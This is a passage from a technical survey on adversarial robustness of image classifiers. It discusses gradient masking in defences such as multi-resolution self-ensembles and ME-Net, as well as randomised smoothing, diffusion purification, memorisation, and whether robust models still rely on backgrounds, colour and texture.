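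Croce and Hein provide a version of AutoAttack for models that use randomness, which averages the gradient over 20 random draws. They describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, not the strongest possible one. It attacks the model as given, whereas a person can notice that one component is making the gradient unreliable and work around it.

### A classifier that reads several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that seemed to provide both kinds of evidence used to argue that robust models have learned stable features. They noted that human eyes constantly make small movements, so the brain sees many slightly different versions of a scene. To imitate this, they made four copies of each picture, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and added random noise, shifts and small changes of contrast and colour. They then enlarged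 the copies to the same size and stacked them into a single input for the network.

They also let the network's layers vote. In a standard network, they had found that an attack on the final answer leaves the earlier layers largely unaffected. When an attacked picture of a dog makes the network answer "car", the values in the middle layers still look like those for a dog. They therefore trained a simple linear classifier on each layer and combined the results with a rule they call CrossMax:

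1. For each layer, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that its preferred class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Take the third-highest remaining score for each class, and choose the class for which this is largest.

The rule limits the influence of one badly fooled layer. Suppose three layers score "dog" 5 points above "ship", but an attack has made a fourth layer score "ship" 30 points above "dog". Averaging the scores would give "ship". CrossMax compares the third-highest score for each class, which is 0 for "dog" and −5 for "ship", so the answer is still "dog".

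However, the individual layers are not robust. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests, accuracy fell to zero at whichever layer they attacked directly. The defence therefore works only if no single perturbation can fool enough layers at once.

Without adversarial training, the classifier had a reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Both figures are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The best adversarially trained models that Fort and Lakshminarayanan listed for comparison reached 73.71% and 42.67%. Their own results came from combining three separately trained copies of the whole system and testing on 128 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 512 from CIFAR-100. Their table also gives lower figures for the individual attacks, such as 40.63% and 37.32% on CIFAR-100. Since the classifier's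 answers are partly random, the result may depend on whether one counts them during the attack or afterwards.

The images looked just as good. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey square, followed the gradient for 400 steps and got recognisable objects. They showed four examples for each of the 100 classes. When they started from photographs, the search turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and a white cloud into snow on a mountain. These changes used a budget of 128/255, sixteen times the usual one.

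Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw the results as support for their Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that if the perturbations that fool a model usually make sense to people, the model will be robust too. This reverses the direction taken by Tsipras and colleagues, who had gone from robustness to clean images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also compared variants of CrossMax and concluded that it was very likely not masking gradients by accident.

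### What a better attack found

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024, revised 2025), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues tested models they had trained with the released code. Before building a stronger attack, they ran two checks that suggested masking.

They first plotted the loss around a picture as they changed it in two directions, one of which led towards a known adversarial example. The surface was full of sharp spikes, where a gradient search easily gets stuck. Using the same random changes every time made it much smoother. Averaging over many random draws revealed a broad overall slope with only small spikes. An attack could follow that slope, but the gradient from a single random draw was a poor guide to it.

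The other check was a unit test by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, which tests the attack rather than the defence. The evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial perturbation within the budget, then runs the original attack. A good attack should succeed every time, but the one from the original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failure to find a perturbation cannot show that a model has none.

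Zhang and colleagues then improved the attack in stages. The table shows how much accuracy remained on 100 test pictures from each collection, with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Plain gradient search, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
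| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Stronger of two adaptive attacks for each picture | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, found perturbations that fooled this altered copy, and then tried them on the real model. The perturbations worked better than those from a direct attack on the real model, though it should have withstood them if CrossMax had made it robust. CrossMax had therefore been masking the gradient, which explains much of the original result.

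With only 100 pictures, the final figures have a sampling error of about three percentage points, far too small to explain the drop. In Croce and Hein's tests, an early adversarially trained network kept 44.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at the same budget. A program that gave every picture the same answer would score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, so 11% shows almost no robustness. On CIFAR-100, 14% is well above the 1% that program would score, so some robustness may remain.

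Zhang and colleagues did not test the adversarially trained versions, and they could not test the three-copy system behind the 72% and 48% figures because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released it or its training code. But the three-copy system uses the same kind of randomness and the same voting rule as the models they tested, and its figures come only from AutoAttack, so there is little reason to trust those figures.

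### The evaluators' own mistake

The first version of the re-evaluation, from late 2024, wrongly put the defence's robust accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error to a bug in the attack code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of from the original. When Fort repeated the procedure, the largest change grew from 8/255 to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds it could reach an easily visible 160/255.

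The evaluators acknowledged the error, corrected the attack and combined their work with an independent evaluation that three other researchers had done at about the same time. In the revised study, one program saves the attacked pictures and a separate one checks them against the originals. The 11% and 14% figures come from this revised study.

In his note responding to the faulty version, Fort accepts that the defence has some weakness but argues that it is still meaningfully robust. He tested a larger system that used 54 layers with his own correctly bounded attacks, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict the 14%, because the models and attacks differ. It is less than half of the original 48%, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

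Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model, because they change what people see. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible labels. Like the model, they mostly chose "road" for a picture of a house and "mountain" for a picture of the sea. The objection is reasonable in principle, since robust accuracy assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes the right answer. But two pictures with a restricted choice of labels cannot show how often attacks change it. Zhang and colleagues found that some perturbations from their corrected attack resembled the new class and others did not.

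### The same pattern in ME-Net

An earlier defence had followed much the same course. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned that adversarial perturbations are local patterns, while people recognise objects by their overall structure. Their method deletes random pixels and fills the gaps with a mathematical technique that favours simple, large-scale patterns. The network learns from these rebuilt pictures and sees a newly rebuilt version of each test picture. Yang and colleagues hoped this would make the network rely on structures that people recognise.

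On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they reported 40.8% robust accuracy for the method alone and 52.8% with adversarial training. They used up to 1,000 attack steps and designed two adaptive attacks, but both did worse than the standard attack they modified. That was a warning sign, because an attack designed for a specific defence should do better than a general one.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the attacks did not properly account for ME-Net's random deletion of pixels. When they averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions, accuracy fell from 35% to 15% for one version of ME-Net without adversarial training. For the version with adversarial training, it fell from 50% to 32%, although the same kind of network scored above 40% with adversarial training alone. They suspected that the attack used in training had been too weak to teach the network much. Croce and Hein independently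 found similar accuracies with AutoAttack, 18.2% and 26.3% respectively.

While looking for bugs in their attack, Tramèr and colleagues removed the rebuilding step and examined the underlying network. They found that its gradients were highly interpretable, like those of adversarially trained networks, and they could not push its accuracy below 10%. The interpretable gradients therefore came with a little robustness, which fits the finding by Ganz, Kawar and Elad that training for aligned gradients makes networks somewhat more robust. However, the gradients did not indicate how robust the network was.

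### Why the clean images were misleading

Zhang and colleagues point out that the images from the multi-resolution classifier show only that the search works when large changes are allowed. The images had seemed to be evidence against masking, because a gradient that can turn a grey square into an apple must contain useful information. Suppose that moving every pixel one step in the right direction raises the loss by 0.1 on average, but random noise shifts each reading by about 2. Over 128 steps the loss rises by 12.8, which is much larger than the noise. Over the 8 steps of the usual budget it rises by only 0.8, so a search that relies on single readings can easily move in the wrong direction.

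The classifier's design may also explain part of the images' clean appearance. Shrinking a picture from 32 pixels wide to 4 merges each block of 64 pixels into one value. The part of the gradient that passes through this small copy pushes all 64 pixels in roughly the same direction, which favours broad shapes over speckles. Direct Ascent Synthesis puts a similar image prior in the search procedure. Here the prior is part of the classifier, so even a search that changes the pixels directly will produce smoother images. When a classifier's input step favours smooth changes in this way, clean images are weaker evidence of robustness, even if the search itself has no prior.

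Both defences had high accuracy under the attacks their designers tried, along with clean gradients or images, but most of the reported robustness of each was not real. It therefore no longer counts as evidence that the classifiers avoided pixel-level shortcuts. This doesn't prove that either classifier relied on them, since a network can be fragile for other reasons, such as overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues still think the multi-resolution idea is valuable for other purposes. People can use it to visualise what a model responds to, and to generate and edit images with a single CLIP model. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used it for attacks, making perturbations that transferred to commercial systems whose internals they could not see. One of these systems, GPT-4, mistook an altered picture of Stephen Hawking for a Rick Astley music video.

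## Can a model be robust without having learned stable features?

Better attacks removed most of the robustness reported for ME-Net and the multi-resolution classifier. Other models remain robust, some with a mathematical proof, but the reason may be something other than better features. The simplest example is a program that labels every picture "cat". No perturbation changes its answer, so it would get a perfect score on a test that only measured whether the answer changes, although it uses no information from the picture.

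Robust accuracy avoids this mistake by counting only correct answers. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also matters when comparing how much accuracy networks lose under attack. Suppose one network labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and another labels 50, and each still gets 45 right after an attack. The second keeps nine tenths of its correct answers and the first keeps half, but the second looks steadier only because it started with fewer.

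### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g with provable robustness. It adds random noise to a picture many times, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + z) = c ), where z is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation can change g's answer if its ℓ2 length is below

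R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Here pA is the share of noisy copies that f puts in the most common class, and pB is the share it puts in the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. An attacker limited to that radius could change 1,000 pixel values by about nine steps each.

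The proof relies on overlap. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the cloud is so wide that its old and new positions mostly coincide. For the case of two classes, Cohen and colleagues worked out which f would lose the most votes from such a shift. It is a classifier with a straight boundary at right angles to δ, and after the shift it still gives the original class a share of

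Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the example, a perturbation of length 1 leaves Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, of the votes. The share falls to one half at a length of 1.16, where the guarantee ends. Researchers can't calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from many noisy copies, often 100,000, and use a cautious lower bound. The guarantee then has a small, known chance of being wrong.

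The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it holds whichever features f uses. It covers only the vote, and f on its own may still be easy to fool. f has to classify noisy pictures well to get a useful radius, but even a faint pattern can survive heavy noise if it is spread over the whole picture.

Suppose the cat and dog pictures with the invisible grid are 224 pixels wide and high, so each has 150,528 values. A linear classifier adds these values with plus and minus signs that match the grid, and the rest of the picture cancels out in the sum. To change its answer, an attacker has to shift every value by just over two steps, a change with an ℓ2 length of about 3.04. Noise with σ = 1 hides the grid at any single pixel but largely cancels out in the sum, so the classifier still identifies the grid correctly in 99.9% of noisy copies.

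The formula therefore gives a radius of 3.04, slightly more than the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, even though the classifier responds to nothing a person can see. The classifier has no robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows about four times the change needed to fool it.

Cohen and colleagues also point out that the radius becomes infinite only as pA approaches 1, which would require f to give the same answer almost everywhere. Such an f would behave like the program that labels every picture "cat". Their ImageNet classifiers lost accuracy even before reaching that extreme. The one with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the one with σ = 1 only 44%.

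### A denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy pictures, so smoothing it directly gives poor results. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) solved this by putting a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the guarantee still holds. This is because the theorem allows any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

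Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. They added noise to the picture, told the diffusion model how much noise to expect, and had it estimate the original picture in a single step. Then they passed the estimate to a standard classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet. They repeated this 10,000 times for each picture and did not retrain either network.

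The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test pictures for which the system gives the correct label and has a proven radius at least as large as the one stated:

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% |

These figures are lower bounds, so no future attack can reduce them. But the classifier's weights haven't changed, so it computes the same features as before. If an attacker could send images directly to it, it would presumably be as fragile as any other standard classifier.

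### Purification and its re-evaluation

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model without the vote. Their method, DiffPure, adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture, removes it in many small steps and classifies the result once. The noise has to be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to leave the object recognisable. Without a vote there is no certificate, so the evidence for robustness comes from testing the method against attacks.

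Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure with a standard CIFAR-10 classifier had 89.02% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 70.64% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, had 65.24% under the same attack. DiffPure also did well against types of attack that other networks had not been trained against. Under small, smooth distortions of the picture, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

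One of their experiments suggested that much of the robustness came from randomness. When they made the denoising steps deterministic, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this to mean that randomness protects the system, but it could equally mean that randomness had been interfering with the attack.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that the attack was indeed too weak. To save memory, Nie and colleagues had calculated the gradient with a numerical method that can be inaccurate. Lee and Kim attacked a shortened version of the denoising process, for which they could calculate the gradient directly, and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each of 200 attack steps. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 46.84%. AutoAttack with the same improved gradients left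 it at 63.60%, so the choice of attack also mattered. Robust accuracy for a related purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), another purification paper, cites several later studies that also found AutoAttack too lenient on diffusion models.

Unlike the multi-resolution classifier, DiffPure kept much of its robustness. Its accuracy was still 79.45% under Lee and Kim's stronger attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. At the ℓ∞ budget, its robustness depends on what the attacker knows. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) cites an evaluation in which the attacker knew exactly which random noise the defence would add, and robust accuracy was only 16.8%. A real attacker would not normally know this, so 16.8% is a pessimistic estimate of the system's security, but it is a better estimate of how much of a perturbation's effect the denoising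 itself removes.

Yuezhang and Wei also found that purification moves attacked pictures further from the originals, which contradicts the natural explanation that it works by moving them back. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 to 3.64. Purification helps by drawing slightly different versions of a picture together. With the random noise held fixed, a cluster of such versions shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. They ended up in nearly the same place, though not at the original picture, so the classifier usually gave them all the same answer. Diffusion models that compressed these clusters more also kept more robustness when the noise was fixed.

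### Is the model the classifier or the whole pipeline?

The argument from robustness concludes that "the model" has learned stable features. When a denoiser is placed in front of a classifier, "the model" could mean the classifier or the whole pipeline. If it means the classifier, the conclusion is false, because the classifier's weights have not changed and it is not robust on its own. If it means the pipeline, the model is robust, and a defender of the argument can reply that the stable features are in the denoiser. A denoiser can only restore a noisy picture if it has learned what pictures look like, including edges, textures and the shapes of common objects.

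This reply has good support. Yuezhang and Wei attribute the compression to what the diffusion model learned from its training images. Carlini and colleagues observed that repeated denoising makes the denoiser fill in missing detail, which shifts part of the classification task onto it. They got better accuracy with a single denoising step, which leaves more of that task to the classifier.

But a denoiser can model what pictures look like without distinguishing the parts that identify a cow. The one in the ImageNet experiment works without class labels, so it has no basis for favoring the cow over the grass when it restores a picture. Yuezhang and Wei found that diffusion models mainly shrink changes that lead away from natural-looking pictures and largely preserve changes from one natural-looking picture to another. If grass were replaced with sand, the picture would still look natural, so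 the denoiser would largely preserve the change, and a classifier that relies on grass would still misclassify the cow.

A denoiser might even preserve a pixel-level shortcut. If every training picture carried either the cat grid or the dog grid, an ideal denoiser would learn to restore whichever grid was more likely to be under the noise. Nobody seems to have tested this on real pixel-level traces, such as those left by cameras or compression. The pipeline's robustness therefore shows that the denoiser removes many perturbations unlike its training pictures, but gives much less information about what the classifier uses in the denoised picture.

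### Thresholding pixels on MNIST

On some datasets, a much simpler front end than a diffusion model is enough to make a classifier robust. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and nearly all their pixels are completely black or white. The usual ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A program that sets every value below 0.5 to 0 and every other value to 1 undoes any such change to a black or white pixel, because the attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7. Only the few grey pixels at the edges of the strokes can cross the threshold.

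Madry and colleagues had trained a network on MNIST adversarially in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and it kept more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, asked whether it had really learned more causal features. They compared it with an ordinary network and with a similar network that thresholds its input but has no adversarial training. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, they used an ℓ0 budget, which limits how many pixels an attacker may change and lets each one change by any amount. They applied many attacks and counted the best one for each picture:

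| Network | Unaltered | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Thresholded input | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained (ℓ∞) | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |

Thresholding alone raises ℓ∞ robustness from 0% to 64%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network. The typical perturbation needed to cause an error is 0.34 for both networks. Most of the adversarially trained network's ℓ∞ robustness could therefore come from an operation that contains no information about digits, though this doesn't prove that the network thresholds pixels internally.

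The other columns support that suspicion. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets an attacker change all 784 pixels, for a total ℓ2 length of up to 8.4, but hardly any of them cross the threshold. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is much smaller but lets an attacker move nine black pixels to 0.5. Thresholding doesn't protect against that, and the thresholded network keeps only 3% accuracy. The adversarially trained network keeps 35%, so it must have learned more than a threshold. But when an attacker can change 12 pixels freely, its accuracy falls to zero, below that of the ordinary network.

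These results also weaken the evidence from one experiment in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, in which Madry's network seemed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations until they changed the digit for a human reader. Madry and colleagues had found that the typical ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network was larger than 5. Schott and colleagues got 1.4 with an attack that avoids gradient masking because it uses only the network's predictions. Their perturbations were visible but made little sense as changes to a digit. Starting from random noise, they also made images that looked like no digit but that the network labelled with at least 90% confidence. This network therefore had high robust accuracy at one budget without producing the clean images that the argument would lead us to expect.

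Schott and colleagues proposed a different classifier, which learns a separate generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best reproduces the picture. It kept 80% accuracy at the ℓ2 budget and 78% at the ℓ0 budget, and it tended to misclassify pictures that a person would also find ambiguous. At the ℓ∞ budget it kept only 8%. Thresholding its input raised this to 77% but lowered the ℓ2 figure to 39%. Judged by ℓ∞ robustness alone, the version without thresholding would have looked almost as fragile as the ordinary network. The classifier's design makes gradients hard to calculate. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage, and they wrote a special attack to reduce that risk.

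### Memorising the training pictures

A network can also be robust on particular pictures because it has memorised them. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random label and trained networks adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. No general feature of the pictures can predict these labels, so a network can fit them only by learning each picture separately.

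The standard form of adversarial training failed on this task, but a variant called TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training pictures, both unaltered and attacked. TRADES minimises

L( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ of D( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

where x′ is any picture within the budget of x and D measures how much the network's answers for the two pictures differ. The first term teaches the network the label of the unaltered picture, and the second spreads that answer over the pictures nearby. In the early stages of training, accuracy rose on unaltered pictures while robust accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that the network memorised the pictures first and became robust around them later. Standard adversarial training has no separate term for unaltered pictures, and its gradients changed too abruptly for it to make progress. It succeeded too when Dong and colleagues began with unaltered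 pictures and phased in the attacked ones.

Common safeguards against memorisation, such as randomly altering the training pictures, made little difference. Robust accuracy on training pictures therefore doesn't show that a model has learned useful features; only tests on new pictures can provide evidence of that. Dong and colleagues argue that memorisation is harmful even when the labels are correct. Some pictures are so close to another class that their attacked versions don't clearly match their label. Fitting these versions may explain why robust accuracy on new pictures often falls late in adversarial training.

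Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call a training picture hard if the network keeps getting it wrong during training. In their account, a hard picture contains no robust features, only non-robust ones and a "memorization feature" specific to that picture. This feature acts as a robust feature during training and as a non-robust one on new pictures.

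Lee and colleagues assume this behaviour in their mathematical model. A memorised feature has a high average value in training and a low one at test time, and the attack budget lies between the two. Suppose the averages are 0.5 and 0.1, with positive values favouring the correct label, and an attacker can lower the feature by 0.3. The attack lowers the average to 0.2 in training, which still supports the correct label, but to −0.2 at test time, which supports the wrong one. From this assumption, they prove that adding hard pictures to the training set lowers robust accuracy.

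They then tested what the assumption implies for real networks on CIFAR-10:

- A network trained adversarially on all 50,000 pictures reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest ones. A network trained without those pictures scored 0% on them, whereas easy pictures left out of training caused no such collapse.
- Adversarial training on only the 10,000 hardest pictures gave 8.68% robust accuracy on the test set, below the 10% expected from guessing. The 10,000 easiest gave 39.56%.
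- Removing the 10,000 hardest pictures from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 87.19% to 84.70%.

Lee and colleagues measured memorisation of whole pictures, but they did not identify a memorised feature inside a network and measure how it responds to attack. They say the experiments support the assumption "to a certain degree". The 0% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they selected the pictures for being hard to classify, and we should expect a network that has never seen them to get most of them wrong. The training run with only hard pictures is better evidence. Standard training on the same pictures gave 77.60% accuracy on unaltered test pictures, almost the same as with the easy ones, so the hard pictures contain information that carries over to new pictures, and nearly all of it is fragile.

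The network trained on the full training set reached 51.80% robust accuracy on new pictures. Memorisation cannot explain this result unless the test set contains near copies of training pictures. Memorisation matters most when someone judges a network by its behaviour on pictures it was trained on, for example by displaying gradients or altered versions of those pictures.

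## Do robust models still rely on backgrounds, colour and texture?

Suppose every picture in one class has a mean brightness of 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every picture in another class has a mean of 0.55. A classifier averages the pixel values and compares the result with a threshold of 0.50. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most about 0.031, so the mean also moves by at most about 0.031. Each picture's mean is 0.05 from the threshold, so no attack within the budget can change the classifier's answer, and its robust accuracy is 100%.

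The classifier has still learned nothing about the objects. If someone photographs the brighter class in a slightly darker room, so that every pixel value falls by 0.06, it gets all those pictures wrong. Measuring perturbations by the ℓ2 norm doesn't expose the problem either. In a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, moving the mean by 0.05 takes a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at least 2.77, more than five times the budget Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

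Differences in brightness, colour and background are often large compared with the usual perturbation budgets, so a network could rely on any of them and still do well on a robustness test.

### A tint that raises robust accuracy

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, built a similar shortcut into CIFAR-10. They tinted most pictures from five of the classes red and most from the other five green by adding 0.25 to every value in one colour channel, about eight times the 8/255 usually allowed in an attack. At the strongest setting, 19 pictures had the expected tint for every one with the opposite tint. They trained networks on these pictures in the standard way, then attacked the networks on test pictures tinted in the same proportions.

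Models were more accurate under attack when the tint was more reliable. A reliable tint also makes the task easier without an attack, but the accuracy gap between the most and least reliable tints was up to four times as large under attack. Making the pictures brighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested real backgrounds on networks that had already gone through adversarial training. They used ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. In one version, each object's background is replaced with one from another picture of the same class, and in another version the new background can come from any class. They fine-tuned and tested networks on each version. Robust accuracy was higher when the backgrounds matched the class, and in nearly all cases matching backgrounds helped more under attack than on pictures that had not been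 attacked. Robust accuracy can therefore rise because a network can use the background as a shortcut.

### How adversarial training can add weight to a shortcut

Moayeri and colleagues also worked out when adversarial training itself makes a model rely more on such features. They considered a linear model that predicts a number from a list of features. Only some of the features, called core features, determine the correct number. The others, called spurious features, merely correlate with the core ones, which makes them shortcuts. For a model with weights θ, the average squared error under the worst attack is

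c₂σ² + ( c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q )²

Here σ² is the average squared error without an attack, ε is the budget, c₁ is √(2/π) or about 0.80, and c₂ is 1 − c₁² or about 0.36. The term ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest an attacker can move the prediction, and it depends on the norm of the attack:

- For an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, ‖θ‖_q is the largest single weight.
- For an ℓ2 budget, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
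- For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs.

Suppose an outline feature and a grass feature always have the same value in the training data. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the outline makes the same predictions as one that puts 0.5 on each. The first model's weight norm ‖θ‖_q is 1 for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The second model's is 0.5 for ℓ1 attacks, 0.71 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ∞. Adversarial training with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget therefore favours the model that uses grass, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget, so splitting the weight doesn't help.

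The ℓ∞ result changes if the grass feature has a larger scale. Suppose the grass feature is 3 whenever the outline is 1. A weight of one third on grass alone then gives the same predictions, and ‖θ‖_q falls from 1 to 0.33, so the best model under attack ignores the outline. The brightness classifier has the same advantage, because the classes differ in brightness by more than the attacker can change.

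In real data the correlation is imperfect, so using grass lowers accuracy somewhat, and how much a robust model uses it depends on the attack budget. Moayeri and colleagues calculated the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, a larger budget shifted more weight to the spurious features. Under ℓ1 attacks, their share of the squared weights levelled off at three fifths, where all five features have equal weights. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the spurious features received weight only when their scale was larger than the core features'. When the researchers disturbed the correlation, models that used all the features consistently lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

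In the model, core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This assumption fits backgrounds, such as the grass behind a cow, better than colour, which may belong to the object as well as its surroundings. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

### Twenty robust networks on five datasets

To see whether real networks behave the same way, Moayeri and colleagues compared standard ResNet18 and ResNet50 networks with twenty adversarially trained ones. They used five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255, all on ImageNet. The table compares the robust networks with standard ones of the same design:

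| Dataset | What the researchers changed | Trained with ℓ2 budgets | Trained with ℓ∞ budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Backgrounds from the same class or a random one | 9 of 10 lost more accuracy | 5 of 10 lost more accuracy |
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 10 of 10 lost more accuracy | 6 of 10 lost more accuracy |
| RIVAL10 | Noise on the object or on the background | Relatively less sensitive to the object | Relatively less sensitive to the object |
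| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise on core or other regions | Relatively less sensitive to core regions | No such decrease |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in unusual positions in people's homes | Lost more accuracy, relative to ImageNet | Lost more accuracy, relative to ImageNet |

Robust models can rely on backgrounds much more than standard ones do. When ImageNet-9 backgrounds were replaced with ones from random classes, the robust ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its correct answers, compared with 9.7% for the standard network. On both ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, the loss grew almost steadily with the training budget.

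For ℓ∞ training the evidence is much weaker. Five out of ten is what we would expect if the training made no difference, and six is hardly more. Moayeri and colleagues noted that their theory doesn't explain why ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced reliance on the background in a wider ResNet50. For Salient ImageNet-1M, they suggested an explanation based on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes instead of ten, some backgrounds differ only slightly from those of a wrong class, so a small perturbation can make them misleading and adversarial training is less likely to increase reliance on them.

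The datasets also measure different things. In ImageNet-9, only the background changes and the object stays the same, so a drop in accuracy is good evidence that a network relies on backgrounds. In Waterbirds, the researchers trained a new final layer on top of each network, so the result shows how that layer uses the network's features rather than how the original final layer did. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects as well as their backgrounds. A network might fail on a chair lying on its side because the outline is different, even if it doesn't rely on the background.

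Lower accuracy could explain part of the difference. The ResNet50 with the ℓ2 budget of 5 labelled 56.13% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.80% for the standard one. A network that is worse at recognising objects may depend more on their surroundings, however it was trained. Moayeri and colleagues allowed for this by comparing proportions, but they did not compare the robust networks with standard networks of equally low accuracy.

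### Attention to the background

Some later evidence concerns a variant, inverse adversarial training, which trains a network to give an attacked picture class scores similar to those of an inverse example. An inverse example is a picture perturbed to lower the loss instead of raising it, which makes the network more confident in the correct label.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, used heat maps to estimate which parts of a picture contributed most to the network's answer, then measured how much these parts overlapped with the object and with the background. As they strengthened the inverse perturbation, the inverse-trained network's overlap with the background increased markedly compared with that of an ordinary adversarially trained network, but its overlap with the object showed no comparable increase.

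The measurements include no standard network, so they can't show that adversarial training in general increases attention to backgrounds. The researchers also defined the background as the regions with low activation in a heat map, which may differ from what a person would mark as background. A heat map shows roughly where the network responds, but not whether its answer depends on the background. Replacing the background, as in ImageNet-9, tests for that dependence.

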